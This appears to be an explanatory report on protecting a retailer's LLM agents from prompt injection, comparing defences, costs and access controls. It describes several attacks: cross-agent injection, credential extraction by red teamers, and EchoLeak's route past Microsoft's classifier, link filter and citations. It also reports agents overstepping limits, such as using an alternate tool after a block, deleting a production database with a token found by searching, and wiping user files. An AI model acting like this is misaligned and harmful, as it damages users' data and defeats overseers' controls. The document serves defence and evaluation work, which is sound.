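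The safeguard can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, connected three agents that each ran it. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent included a summary of what was fetched in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and planned an extra email that sent the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted data between agents separately from instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the separate channel. The fix reduced utility, though less for the strongest models. The retailer would face the same problem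 if its assistant passed cases to a separate refunds agent.

### CaMeL's results beside a newer design

*APEX* (2026) describes a design that fixes less in advance. It turns the request into a contract that states which effects the user has authorised and where each detail may come from, but lets the agent choose its own steps. When the agent proposes an effect, such as sending an email, APEX tries to reconstruct every detail of the call from the contract and the record of earlier tool results, and rejects the call if it can't. APEX also plants decoy values in the content the agent reads, where a legitimate task would never pick them up. If a decoy appears in a call, the agent has used information that the task did not authorise.

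The developers of APEX compared it with CaMeL and other defences, including Spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. They used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, throughout, and tested on AgentDojo and part of Agent Security Bench (ASB), which places the attacker's tools beside the ones the task needs. The utility figures are for tasks without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | ASB utility | ASB attack success |
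|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 17.0% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| Spotlighting | 94.8% | 0.2% | 92.2% | 51.1% |
| CaMeL | 76.3% | 1.1% | 88.2% | 13.8% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL, the agent completed 74 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, 12 fewer than without a defence. Spotlighting beat CaMeL on both AgentDojo measures, even though it enforces nothing. However, it stopped few of the ASB attacks. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore poor evidence that a defence offers a firm guarantee.

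The 13.8% attack success rate against CaMeL on ASB is surprisingly high for a design that fixes the plan in advance. These figures come from the developers of APEX, a rival system, and the result may depend on the policies they gave CaMeL. Their adaptive attack on a subset of ASB raised the success rate against CaMeL from 10.8% to 26.3% and left APEX at zero. The highest rate against APEX across the study's six benchmarks was 0.56%, but APEX may do worse against other adaptive attacks, as SecOPD did.

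There is little sign of CaMeL in production. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as a design pattern and names no product that runs on it, while *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes what an enterprise version would need. A buyer should expect to build the system unless a supplier can demonstrate a working one.

### Checks at every stage of the agent's work

CaMeL and APEX both depend on interpreting the user's request correctly before work begins. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard built into the agent framework that relies more on judging events as they happen. SafeHarness filters incoming content, sorts tools into five levels of privilege, and uses fixed rules to give each proposed call a risk score. It allows low-scoring calls, blocks high-scoring ones, and sends those in between to a second model to judge. If that model's verdict is uncertain, SafeHarness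 prompts it again to judge whether the user's wishes or an injection led to the call. When SafeHarness confirms an attack, it restores an earlier saved state and withdraws the most dangerous tools until the agent has behaved safely for a while.

SafeHarness reduced attack success from 39–62% to 20–38% across three agent set-ups and two modes of DeepSeek-V3.2. This was a much weaker result than APEX's, but the tests covered more kinds of attack, including hostile text in the task and forged conversation history. SafeHarness barely changed task completion in two of the set-ups. In the third, where a second agent reviewed each step, completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9% in one of the modes. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to SafeHarness blocking unsafe work, since the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 48.1% to 59.4%.

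In the simplest set-up, a safety policy in the system prompt also cut attack success from 49.2% to 38.7%, while an external filter on inputs and outputs reduced it only to 45.0%. Restoring a saved state is useful for files and the agent's memory, but it can't recall a sent email.

### Which layer stopped the attack

An attack fails whether the model refuses it or the framework blocks it, so an attack success rate doesn't show a buyer which one to strengthen. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) distinguishes refusals from blocks by recording everything that passed between framework and model. The attacker, another agent with a valid login, sent tasks to the target. Each attack tried to get the target to install a program that would then take orders directly from the attacker. Han ran three such attacks 20 times each on every combination of three frameworks (Hermes, OpenClaw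 and Claude Code) and five models from Chinese developers, for a total of 900 attacks.

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began and then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model carried out the attack, but the framework blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The framework stopped 82 (25%) of the 325 attacks that the model fully carried out. A block worked only if it covered every route to the same effect, and the frameworks often blocked one route but left another open. For example, when Hermes blocked the model from writing a file with one tool, the model wrote it with another. The models looked for these routes themselves because they were still working on the task.

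A refund cap inside the retailer's refund tool fails if the assistant can also issue store credit or change the price on an order. A cap in the payment system covers every route that ends in a payment, but store credit would still need its own limit.

Frameworks can do much better than the average. In one attack on the Kimi K2.7 Code model, the model complied in every run under OpenClaw, but OpenClaw blocked the attack each time. Under Claude Code, the same attack on the same model succeeded every time. Only one of the 15 combinations of framework and model, OpenClaw with GLM-5.3, fully withstood all three attacks.

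The percentages describe this test and shouldn't serve as estimates for other systems. Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes and kept their scripts fixed, but a real attacker would adapt to the target's replies. The frameworks also let anyone with a login send any kind of task, and fewer attacks might have succeeded if the login had allowed only certain kinds.

### Labels on incoming content

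Overall, with the same models, attacks succeeded 12% of the time under Hermes, 24% under OpenClaw and 45% under Claude Code. Han traced part of the difference to provenance labels. Hermes began each message from another agent with a warning to treat it as untrusted. OpenClaw's label gave little more than the message's origin, and Claude Code, which has no built-in support for the protocol, added no label.

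Han then tested labels directly on Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running one type of attack 20 times under each condition. Replacing Hermes's warning with neutral wording raised the attack success rate from zero to 60%. In another test, attacks through a malicious tool that was already installed succeeded 95% of the time. After Han added a label warning that nobody had audited the tool's origin, the model refused in all 20 runs. Han also planted a memory of an earlier successful attack. Attacks then succeeded in 35% of runs, but none succeeded when a label marked the memory as unverified.

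These are large effects for a sentence of text, but the tests probably overstate how well the labels work. Han chose the attack and model for which the three frameworks had differed most. Even when no attack succeeded in 20 runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 16%. The attacks also didn't adapt to the labels. A label works only by influencing the model, so an attacker might write text that sounds like the user to exploit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. Spotlighting's poor result on ASB also suggests that marking untrusted text is not enough against some attacks. Han tested only attacks, so we don't know how often the warnings would make a model refuse a legitimate tool. Labels take little effort to add and are worth using, but the retailer should not rely on them to block attacks.

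### Harm that passes every check

Some harm consists entirely of text. In the test of Bunq's banking assistant, the phishing message was the assistant's own answer, so there was no harmful tool call for a policy to refuse. The hidden line in a CV is another example. A framework can treat releasing an answer as an action, as APEX does, but this only partly helps. *APEX* gives the example of a user who authorises a reply based on an email thread whose content an attacker controls. Because the user has authorised both the reply and its source, APEX has no grounds to reject the reply, and its guarantee excludes such cases.

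A permitted action can also be unjustified. A customer's false claim or a misread request from staff can lead to a refund within the cap. The check uses only the order number and the amount, which don't show whether the refund is justified.

An attacker will find it harder to get altered details past a good check. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, while a message from elsewhere supplies a different account. The tool and the amount match what the user wanted, so a check on those alone passes the payment. Tracking untrusted data would catch the change because the account number came from the wrong source, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had forged the bill. The retailer has this problem with changes of address, since a customer's email is the proper source for a new delivery address and also where a fraudster would put a false one.

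*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that several permitted actions may add up to harm that none of them causes alone. The assistant may be allowed to look up a customer's address and to answer a stranger's email, but it should not put the address in the reply. A hundred small refunds can cost more than the single large refund that the cap prevents. A daily limit would stop most of the small refunds, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

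Harmful writes to the agent's own memory are also hard to stop, because an agent that remembers anything has to write to its memory, so these writes look normal. In Red Hat's test, prompts that tried to plant false information there still succeeded 33% to 50% of the time with the sandbox, the network limits and the classifier running. The harm may come in a later session, when the agent acts on the false information as though it were its own record.

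### False blocks and engineering cost

Tight restrictions can block much legitimate work. In the APEX comparison, a defence called Tool Filter, which gives the agent only the tools its task seems to need, held attack success on AgentDojo to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 21 of the 97 tasks. Work often involves steps that nobody can predict at the start. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a login code, which the agent has to fetch and enter.

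Requests that leave the decision to outside content are the hardest to accommodate. *APEX* acknowledges that its contracts can't fully express an instruction such as "execute the TODOs in this email". A support worker who tells the assistant to deal with a complaint is making a similar request. The retailer could break the work into narrower requests, such as "check whether this order qualifies for a refund", but its staff would then make more of the decisions themselves.

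How much a block disrupts a task also depends on what happens next. APEX repairs a rejected call, or hands the rest of the task to a fresh agent that has not read the injection. Without this recovery, attacks on ASB still failed, but the agent completed 62.2% of attacked tasks instead of 85.1%. A retailer with a simpler safeguard could at least pass blocked cases to a person.

The stronger designs take considerable work to build and run. CaMeL replaces the usual agent loop with an interpreter, and somebody has to write and maintain the policies. APEX needs a description of each tool's inputs, outputs and effects, though only once per tool. Li and colleagues measured CaMeL's runtime overhead at 12.95× on a subset of tasks, against 1.63× for ToolFence. A support worker waiting for a reply would notice the difference, but it might not matter for an overnight job.

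A refund cap in the payment system takes only a short rule, adds almost no delay, and needs no revision when the retailer changes models. Customers' data still needs separate protection.

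## Describing the deployment and estimating its losses

To decide whether a hardened model or a further safeguard is worth its cost, the retailer needs to describe its deployment. It can do this in three lists: who can supply text that the model reads, what data the model can access and what actions it can take, and what the worst outcomes would be.

### The three lists

The list of writers includes the support staff, who type requests directly, and everyone whose text reaches the model through other content. Strangers can email the mailbox, customers can fill in the delivery notes on an order, and outside suppliers write the tool descriptions that the framework adds to the input. If the assistant keeps a memory, the list also includes anyone who got text into an earlier session. For each writer, the retailer should note whether it could identify them and which role the framework gives their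 text, because hardening depends on untrusted text arriving in the right role.

The list of data and actions should come from the permissions on the assistant's credentials, since an attacker can try to use anything those permissions allow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, says that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and that security teams must verify whom the agent is acting for. The retailer should therefore record whose request can justify each action. The list should also cover the ways data can leave the system, some of which are easy to overlook. For example, an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or by giving the user a link to click (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

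The list of outcomes follows from the other two. The retailer's might begin like this:

| Outcome | Who could cause it | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A false refund, up to the value of the order | A customer, a stranger, a dishonest worker, or the model by mistake | Sometimes, if it can recover the money |
| The day's complaints go to an outside address | Anyone who can email the mailbox | No |
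| Customers receive a phishing message in the retailer's name | Anyone who can email the mailbox | No |
| A replacement goes to a fraudster's address | Anyone who can email the mailbox | Only until the parcel leaves |

Each row needs its own estimate, because the controls and the costs differ.

### Two quick screens

Before estimating losses, the retailer can check whether its agent has a dangerous combination of abilities. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum also warns about this combination. An attacker who can get text to an agent with all three may be able to make it fetch private data and send it out. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls that rate a failing grade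 in web security.

The trifecta concerns data theft, so it misses a false refund, which needs no private data to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
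- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes paying a refund or editing an order. An agent that needs all three properties must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the organisation needs another reliable way to validate them.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the retailer's. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work without access to sensitive data, which removes B. Either change would defeat the purpose of a complaints assistant. The assistant could instead restrict C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The retailer could do this, though it would take more staff time. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally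 before it opens internal systems.

Passing the test doesn't make a system safe. Meta lists agent mistakes, excessive privileges and spam among the problems the rule doesn't address. The rule also leaves out what Meta considers lower-consequence results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. That exclusion could matter a great deal to a bank. If Bunq's assistant could only answer questions about accounts, it had properties A and B but not C, so it would have passed even though it could still show customers a phishing message.

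A retailer that trusts its staff would not learn from either screen that a worker might want to favour a friend. The screens also give the same result whether attacks come daily or once in ten years, and whether a successful attack costs $149 or $10,000. The retailer needs to estimate its losses to account for these differences.

### The estimate

For each outcome, the expected loss from attacks in a year is:

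expected attack loss = tasks × share of tasks attacked × chance the model complies × chance the safeguard fails × cost per success

With no safeguard, the chance of the safeguard failing is 1. The retailer must then add the cost of the extra ordinary tasks that fail because of the protection, which is the number of those tasks, including those lost to false blocks, multiplied by the cost of each. A benchmark's utility figure usually includes false blocks already, so the retailer shouldn't count them twice. The retailer must also add licence, engineering and running costs. The best option is the one with the lowest total, provided the retailer could survive the worst single loss.

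In this illustrative example, a retailer handles 100,000 tasks a year, attackers target one in 1,000, and each failed task costs $5 of a worker's time. The retailer runs Qwen3.6-27B and is considering the version hardened with Meta-SecAlign. In the AgentDojo tests by Chen and colleagues, hardening cut attack success from 26.7% to 2.2% and utility from 89.7% to 87.6%.

Of the year's 100 attacks, 26.7 would succeed against the original model and 2.2 against the hardened one, so hardening prevents 24.5 successful attacks. It also causes 2,100 more tasks to fail, which costs $10,500, or about $430 per attack prevented. Before set-up costs, hardening therefore saves money if a successful attack costs more than that.

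The number of tasks doesn't affect this threshold, because doubling it doubles both the prevented attacks and the failed tasks. The threshold depends heavily on the share of tasks that are attacked. If one task in 100,000 is attacked, hardening prevents only about one successful attack every four years, and the threshold rises to about $43,000.

The refund cap limits the retailer's loss from each false refund to $149, so refunds alone would not justify this hardening. Without the cap, a single false refund of $10,000 would cost the retailer almost as much as a year of the extra failed tasks. A leak of the day's complaints could also cost far more than $430 once the retailer has investigated it and informed the customers.

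The retailer could instead keep the original model and add a safeguard. To match the hardened model's attack success rate, the safeguard would have to stop about 92% of the attacks that succeed against the original model, reducing successes from 26.7 to 2.2.

Hardening Llama-3.3-70B reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 98.1% to 47.1%. To match that, the safeguard would have to stop only about 52% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The requirement is lower because the hardened model protects less against this attack. But an adaptive attacker would also try to get past the safeguard, so 52% may be no easier to reach.

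### Safeguards can cost more utility than hardening

Two other studies on AgentDojo show that safeguards can vary widely in how much they reduce the number of legitimate tasks an agent completes. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model for cybersecurity work, tested guards called S1 and S2 on 32 tasks with two fixed attacks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 legitimate tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. With S1, four attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With S2, two attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 22 tasks.

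*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Fewer than 10% of the static attacks succeeded even without the filter. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

The table puts these results into the retailer's example, with one attack in 1,000 tasks and $5 per failed task.

| Defence | Successes prevented per 100 attacks | Extra failed tasks per 100,000 | Pays if a success costs more than |
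|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 24.5 | 2,100 | $430 |
| S2 guard | 21.9 | 3,125 | $710 |
| S1 guard | 18.8 | 31,250 | $8,300 |
| PIGuard | Under 10 | 35,100 | At least $17,500 |

The models and attacks differed between the studies, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The two guards in *CT0* can be compared with each other. They gave similar protection, but S1 lost ten of the 32 legitimate tasks, ten times as many as the other guard. The exact ratio is unreliable with so few tasks, but a loss of ten is hard to dismiss. PIGuard's attack success rate of zero also did not hold for new attacks. Those that *AutoDojo* generated succeeded 8.2% of the time despite the filter.

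### When both layers fail together

The formula multiplies the model's chance of complying by the safeguard's chance of failing. This is correct if the safeguard's chance of failing was measured on attacks that the model had already complied with. If it was measured in a separate test on attacks of all kinds, the multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, so that an attack that succeeds against the model is no more likely than any other to get past the safeguard.

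Suppose a safeguard misses 10% of all attacks and the hardened model fails to resist 2.2%. If the failures are independent, 0.22% of attacks succeed, or about one in 450. If the safeguard misses every attack that the model fails to resist, 2.2% succeed, or about one in 45. The retailer would then lose ten times what it had estimated by assuming independence.

Some attacks are likely to defeat both layers for the same reason. Chen and colleagues identified 481 cases on the DTaP benchmark in which the injection closely resembled the user's task. These injections succeeded 12.3% of the time against Qwen hardened with SecPO, compared with 7.6% across the whole benchmark. In one case, the user wanted a diagnosis and the injection asked for a plausible but wrong one. The hardened model gave the right diagnosis, but if it had given the wrong one, a check on the action would probably have allowed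 it, because the user had asked the model to record a diagnosis.

Vague requests create a similar problem. In *AutoDojo*'s simulated bank, attacks on undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent and 13.9% when the request specified everything. The pattern generally held with defensive prompts and with filters. A support worker who tells the assistant to "deal with this complaint" may make both the model and the safeguard less effective against attacks.

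Layers are more likely to fail independently when they use different information. A second model that reads the same email may fall for the same wording, whereas a refund cap checks only the refund amount. Even then, asking for a modest refund can help an attacker get past both the cap and the model, because the request stays under the cap and looks more ordinary to the model.

The retailer can avoid the assumption by measuring the safeguard on attacks that its chosen model has obeyed. In Han's experiment, the frameworks measured this way failed about 75% of the time. The retailer should repeat the measurement if it hardens the model, because the few attacks that the model still obeys may be the ones the safeguard is worst at catching.

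### Which input changes the answer most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the Meta-SecAlign example.

| Change to the example | Hardening pays if a success costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | $430 |
| Attackers target one task in 100,000 | $43,000 |
| Attackers adapt their attacks beforehand | $4,200 |
| A safeguard already stops 90% of the attacks the model obeys | $4,300 |
| A failed task costs $50 | $4,300 |
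| Hardening reduces utility by 0.5 points | $100 |

The share of tasks attacked changes the answer most, because its plausible range is so wide. It is also the hardest input to measure. Nobody complains about an attack the model ignores, and a successful one may go unnoticed. A new deployment has no record of attacks, and past records become a poor guide if the retailer gives the assistant access to something more valuable.

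The retailer may not need a precise estimate of the share of tasks that attackers target, because it may be able to judge whether that share is above the level at which hardening pays. If a successful attack costs $149, hardening pays only when attackers target more than about one task in 350. If it costs $10,000, one in 23,000 is enough.

Losses also depend on the type of attacker. The adaptive row assumes attackers rehearse on their own copy of the system and send only the finished email. It uses the persistent attacker's success rates from the SecPO tests, 81.3% against the original Qwen and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Hardening then prevents only 2.5 successes in 100. SecPO would prevent 72.5, with no measured loss of utility, so the choice of training method could matter more than the decision to harden. Attackers who rehearse on the live system increase the number of tasks attacked,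 and their chance of at least one success rises with each attempt.

The utility loss of 2.1 points is uncertain because it amounts to only two tasks. On AgentDyn, the same hardening method raised the number of completed tasks from 43 to 46 out of 60. Across six tests of instruction-following, science and mathematics, the average loss was 0.5 points, the figure in the table's last row. If hardening doesn't reduce utility on the retailer's own tasks, it pays for itself at any cost per success, not counting the set-up cost. The retailer would learn more from a trial on a few hundred real complaints than from any of these benchmarks.

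The two cost figures are averages over very different events. A task that visibly fails may cost $5 to redo, but one the assistant completes incorrectly may cost much more. An average is also a poor guide to a rare loss that could close the business.

### Published rules for choosing

Several recent papers offer simpler advice. One of them, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (July 2026), bases its advice for different settings on tests of 11 jailbreak defences with six small open models. The tests used plain unsafe questions, harmless questions and standard measures of ability. They did not cover hardened models, adaptive attacks or checks on actions, so they can't settle the retailer's choice. The paper's own evidence also gives its advice only weak support.

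For general-purpose assistants, the paper suggests simple rules such as PPL, which rejects input that a language model rates as improbable. PPL preserved scores on ability tests, but the models fully refused 42.9% to 44.9% of ordinary user questions with it, compared with 1.6% to 2.8% without it. At $5 per failed task, refusals on that scale would cost the retailer about $200,000 a year. On five of the six models, PPL reduced the share of unsafe questions answered by no more than one percentage point.

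The recommended defense for high-stakes settings is Self-Defend, in which the model examines a request before answering. It was the most effective at blocking unsafe questions, which justifies the recommendation if blocking them is the only aim. But it also reduced Llama's accuracy on health questions from 53% to 14%, and a hospital would probably consider wrong or missing answers a serious failure too.

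The paper recommends SmoothLLM for adversarial environments, citing its effectiveness against jailbreaks built from unusual strings of characters, but the study did not test those jailbreaks. SmoothLLM processes several altered copies of a request. It took at most four percentage points off the share of plain unsafe questions that were answered, and it increased Llama's response time from 12 seconds to 75.

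Other papers rank models by vulnerability. In *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*, Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026) sent 2,000 jailbreak prompts to each of five models. The success rate ranged from 11.9% for LLaMA-2-70B to 29.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper recommends LLaMA-2-70B "for maximum security". The results don't support that recommendation for an agent, because the study tested only direct attacks, without tools or injected content, and did not measure how well the models did legitimate work. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and the retailer in the example would lose $50,000 a year for every ten points of utility it gave up by choosing an older model.

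The ranking's detailed results also warrant caution. Onitiju and Vakilinia warn against GPT-3.5 Turbo because every "privilege escalation" attack on it succeeded. But that category may have contained only four prompts, since all five models' success rates in it are multiples of 25%.

Their advice to add an external defence is more useful. The one they built detected 83% of attack prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. But the 83% covers all attack prompts, including those the models would have refused anyway. For its estimate, the retailer needs the detection rate for the prompts its model obeys.

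In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) gave ten Llama models 100 attack prompts and asked whether each prompt was safe. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small model trained to classify content, labelled 76% of the prompts unsafe, while two general models with eight billion parameters labelled none unsafe. They advise organisations to prioritise small specialised models.

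This test measured whether a model can recognise an attack, not whether it would obey one. It included no harmless prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The two models that scored zero had not been trained to follow instructions and may have failed to answer in the required form. The results might help a buyer shortlist filters to test for false blocks, but they don't justify running the retailer's assistant on a one-billion-parameter model.

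## Choosing when the users are known

Many organisations give an assistant only to their own staff. The retailer might run a second assistant that answers its purchasing team's questions about stock and supplier prices and drafts purchase orders. Every user has a login, and nobody outside the company can open a session.

There are four reasons to run such an assistant on a general-purpose model with a safeguard. The company knows who is asking, so it can limit each session to that person's permissions and discipline anyone who misuses the assistant. Strangers can't try hundreds of jailbreaks under new names until one works. Staff do similar work every week, so it's practical to write tight rules for the assistant's actions. And the company can use the most capable model without losing any utility to hardening. Each reason depends on conditions that a login alone doesn't guarantee.

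### Carrying the user's identity through to the data

A login identifies the person who opened the session, but it limits what that person can do through the agent only if the systems behind the agent can identify whom it is acting for. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a July 2026 post by the chipmaker's red team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses), reports that a lack of access control was the most common failure in the agents the team had assessed over the previous six months. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network.

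Suppose the head of purchasing connects an agent to her own account and adds it to the company chat. A warehouse worker asks it what each supplier charges. The agent sends the request through her account, so the price database accepts it and returns the prices. The chat has checked the worker's login and the database has checked the head of purchasing's, but no system has checked whether the worker may see the prices. The request will also be logged under her name instead of the worker's, so the company can't rely on the database's log to hold anyone to account.

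The red team often obtained the credentials too, and used them outside the agent. Its members claimed to be "debugging" or to be "admin users", and the agents regularly complied. They also gave agents ordinary-looking tasks that were bound to produce errors, then steered the agents towards "discovering" that a password or key was the cause, until the agents revealed it. Where network limits stopped an agent from sending credentials out, it could still print them in the chat.

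In a post, NVIDIA advises companies to restrict each agent to named users, match its permissions to those of the person using it, and keep long-lived credentials out of its reach. NVIDIA reports that agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack, but doesn't give the number of agents or any success rates. The post recommends NVIDIA's own sandbox among others, but the access-control advice doesn't require a particular product. Help Net Security's *Engineering trust*, by a security lead for Fitbit's health coach, also recommends that every action carry the identity of the user who started it, so that even a manipulated agent can't exceed that user's rights.

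When the agent only answers questions, the check has to happen before the model receives any text. Some companies let the agent search everything and use the system prompt to tell the model what each user may see, but a user can prompt the model to ignore that instruction. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend applying the user's permissions at retrieval instead. The search runs under the access rights the company already maintains, and software filters the results before the model receives them. The warehouse worker's question then returns no prices, so the model cannot reveal them however the question is worded.

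AWS's *Agentic security*, which summarises the same guidance, adds that each agent should have its own identity, with temporary and narrow credentials, and that every action should have a traceable chain of authorisation. The retailer could then see that the agent placed an order and which buyer asked for it.

These controls work with any model, which supports the case for a general-purpose one. Setting them up takes more work than adding a login page.

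### Insiders and stolen accounts

If the agent has the same permissions as its user, a dishonest buyer can reach only what they could already reach by hand, though the agent may make the theft faster. A buyer who may open any supplier's contract could ask for a summary of all of them in one request, so the retailer may want to limit how much data each buyer can retrieve as well as which data.

The threat of discipline has little effect on an employee who is about to leave, and a dishonest employee can blame the assistant or claim that a hidden instruction caused the transfer. To settle such a dispute, the retailer needs a record of what the employee typed and what the model read. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise storing every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter them.

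Someone who has stolen an employee's login gets that employee's permissions and has no reason to fear discipline. They can keep trying until somebody notices. Hundreds of attempts, like those of the persistent attacker in the SecPO tests, would stand out in one employee's history, but only if the company monitors it. Hardening like Meta-SecAlign's doesn't help, because it is designed for honest users. Training a model to put the system prompt above the user could help. NVIDIA finds that the newest models are harder to manipulate, but says an attacker with enough time and skill can still manipulate nearly all of them.

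A genuine employee's session can also carry out a request that the employee never wrote. In June 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that one click on a link to Microsoft's own site could have extracted emails, calendar entries and files, without the victim typing anything. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists one-time login codes among the data at risk. An attacker who already had the victim's password might have used one to take over the account.

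### An outside email in an assistant for employees

EchoLeak, an earlier attack on the same product, didn't need the user to click anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of the researchers at Aim Security who found it. Only an organisation's employees can use Copilot, but it searches their mailboxes, and anyone can send them mail.

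The researchers sent an employee a long email that repeated the same instructions under many headings, such as guides to onboarding new staff and taking leave. Copilot retrieves passages that resemble the user's question, so covering many topics made it more likely to retrieve the email. When the employee later asked about one of those topics, Copilot added the email to the model's input alongside internal documents. The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in that input and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address, including the sensitive information, to the attacker's server.

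Microsoft had defences at several of these steps:

| Defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| A filter that removes outside links and images from answers | The model wrote the link in a second valid format, which the filter missed |
| A browser rule that loads images only from approved sites | One approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address passed to it |
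| References that show the user which sources Copilot used | The email told its reader never to refer to it, "for compliance reasons" |

Permissions did not stop the attack, because it needed only documents the employee was allowed to read. They did limit the possible loss to what that employee could open, which may be a great deal for a finance director.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) records that Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, with no evidence that criminals had used it. Ravia's firm sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in stressing the danger, but Microsoft also treated the flaw as serious enough for an emergency fix.

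Hardening is more relevant to this attack than to a dishonest buyer, because the user was honest and the hostile text came from outside. A hardened model might have ignored the email, although wording that suits the user's task also tends to defeat hardened models. A browser that loaded no images from assistant answers would have closed the automatic route whatever the model wrote. Reddy and Gujral mention another remedy, an option Microsoft reportedly introduced to keep outside communications away from Copilot in certain contexts. This restores the boundary that the login seemed to provide, but Copilot may then miss information the user needs.

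### Predictable work and the cost in utility

Tight rules work well for purchase orders. The ordering software can require an approved supplier, a price that matches the contract and a quantity within the usual range, and still rarely block a legitimate order.

Coding agents are much harder to restrict in this way, even when their only users are the company's own engineers. They routinely have to run tests and install software packages, and NVIDIA points out that an attacker who influences those commands can use them to run any code. Its red team asked agents to install a malicious package it had written, which looked like a normal request, and the package ran the team's code during installation. A second model that reviews commands tends to approve such an installation because it looks normal.

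The company has to restrict these agents' environment more than their commands. Strict limits on network traffic forced the red team to do everything through the agent, which slowed the team down and made its attacks less reliable. NVIDIA also recommends allowing packages only from vetted collections.

The claim that a general-purpose model preserves utility is strongest when hardening would mean switching to a less capable model, such as from GPT-5.5 to the hardened Qwen. The safeguard itself may also reduce utility, especially for varied work that its rules don't fit.

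### Failures without an attacker

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, also removed the backups. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of customers who had come to collect a car.

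The agent had run into a problem and decided to delete a storage volume and recreate it. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the agent then searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete storage. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, shows that the request carried a token, as any legitimate request would.

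Crane said that Cursor's built-in rules and his project's own rules failed at the same time, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Both sets of rules reached the model as text, so it is not surprising that they failed together.

The agent took a destructive approach to completing its user's task. Nobody had given it a hostile instruction, so training against prompt injection would not have helped.

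GPT-5.6 is further evidence that the two problems are separate. OpenAI called it its most robust model against prompt injection, yet it deleted users' files "in a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The model accidentally wiped the user's home directory while trying to change a setting that gives a directory's location. OpenAI had already documented the model's related tendency to exceed what users had authorised by finding another route and taking destructive action instead of asking.

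Developers can train models to avoid such mistakes, but this training is different from training against attacks. OpenAI trained *GPT-5.3-Codex* with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports better resistance to injection and fewer potentially destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol as separate results. A company whose users are honest and whose content is its own should give more weight to the result on destructive actions.

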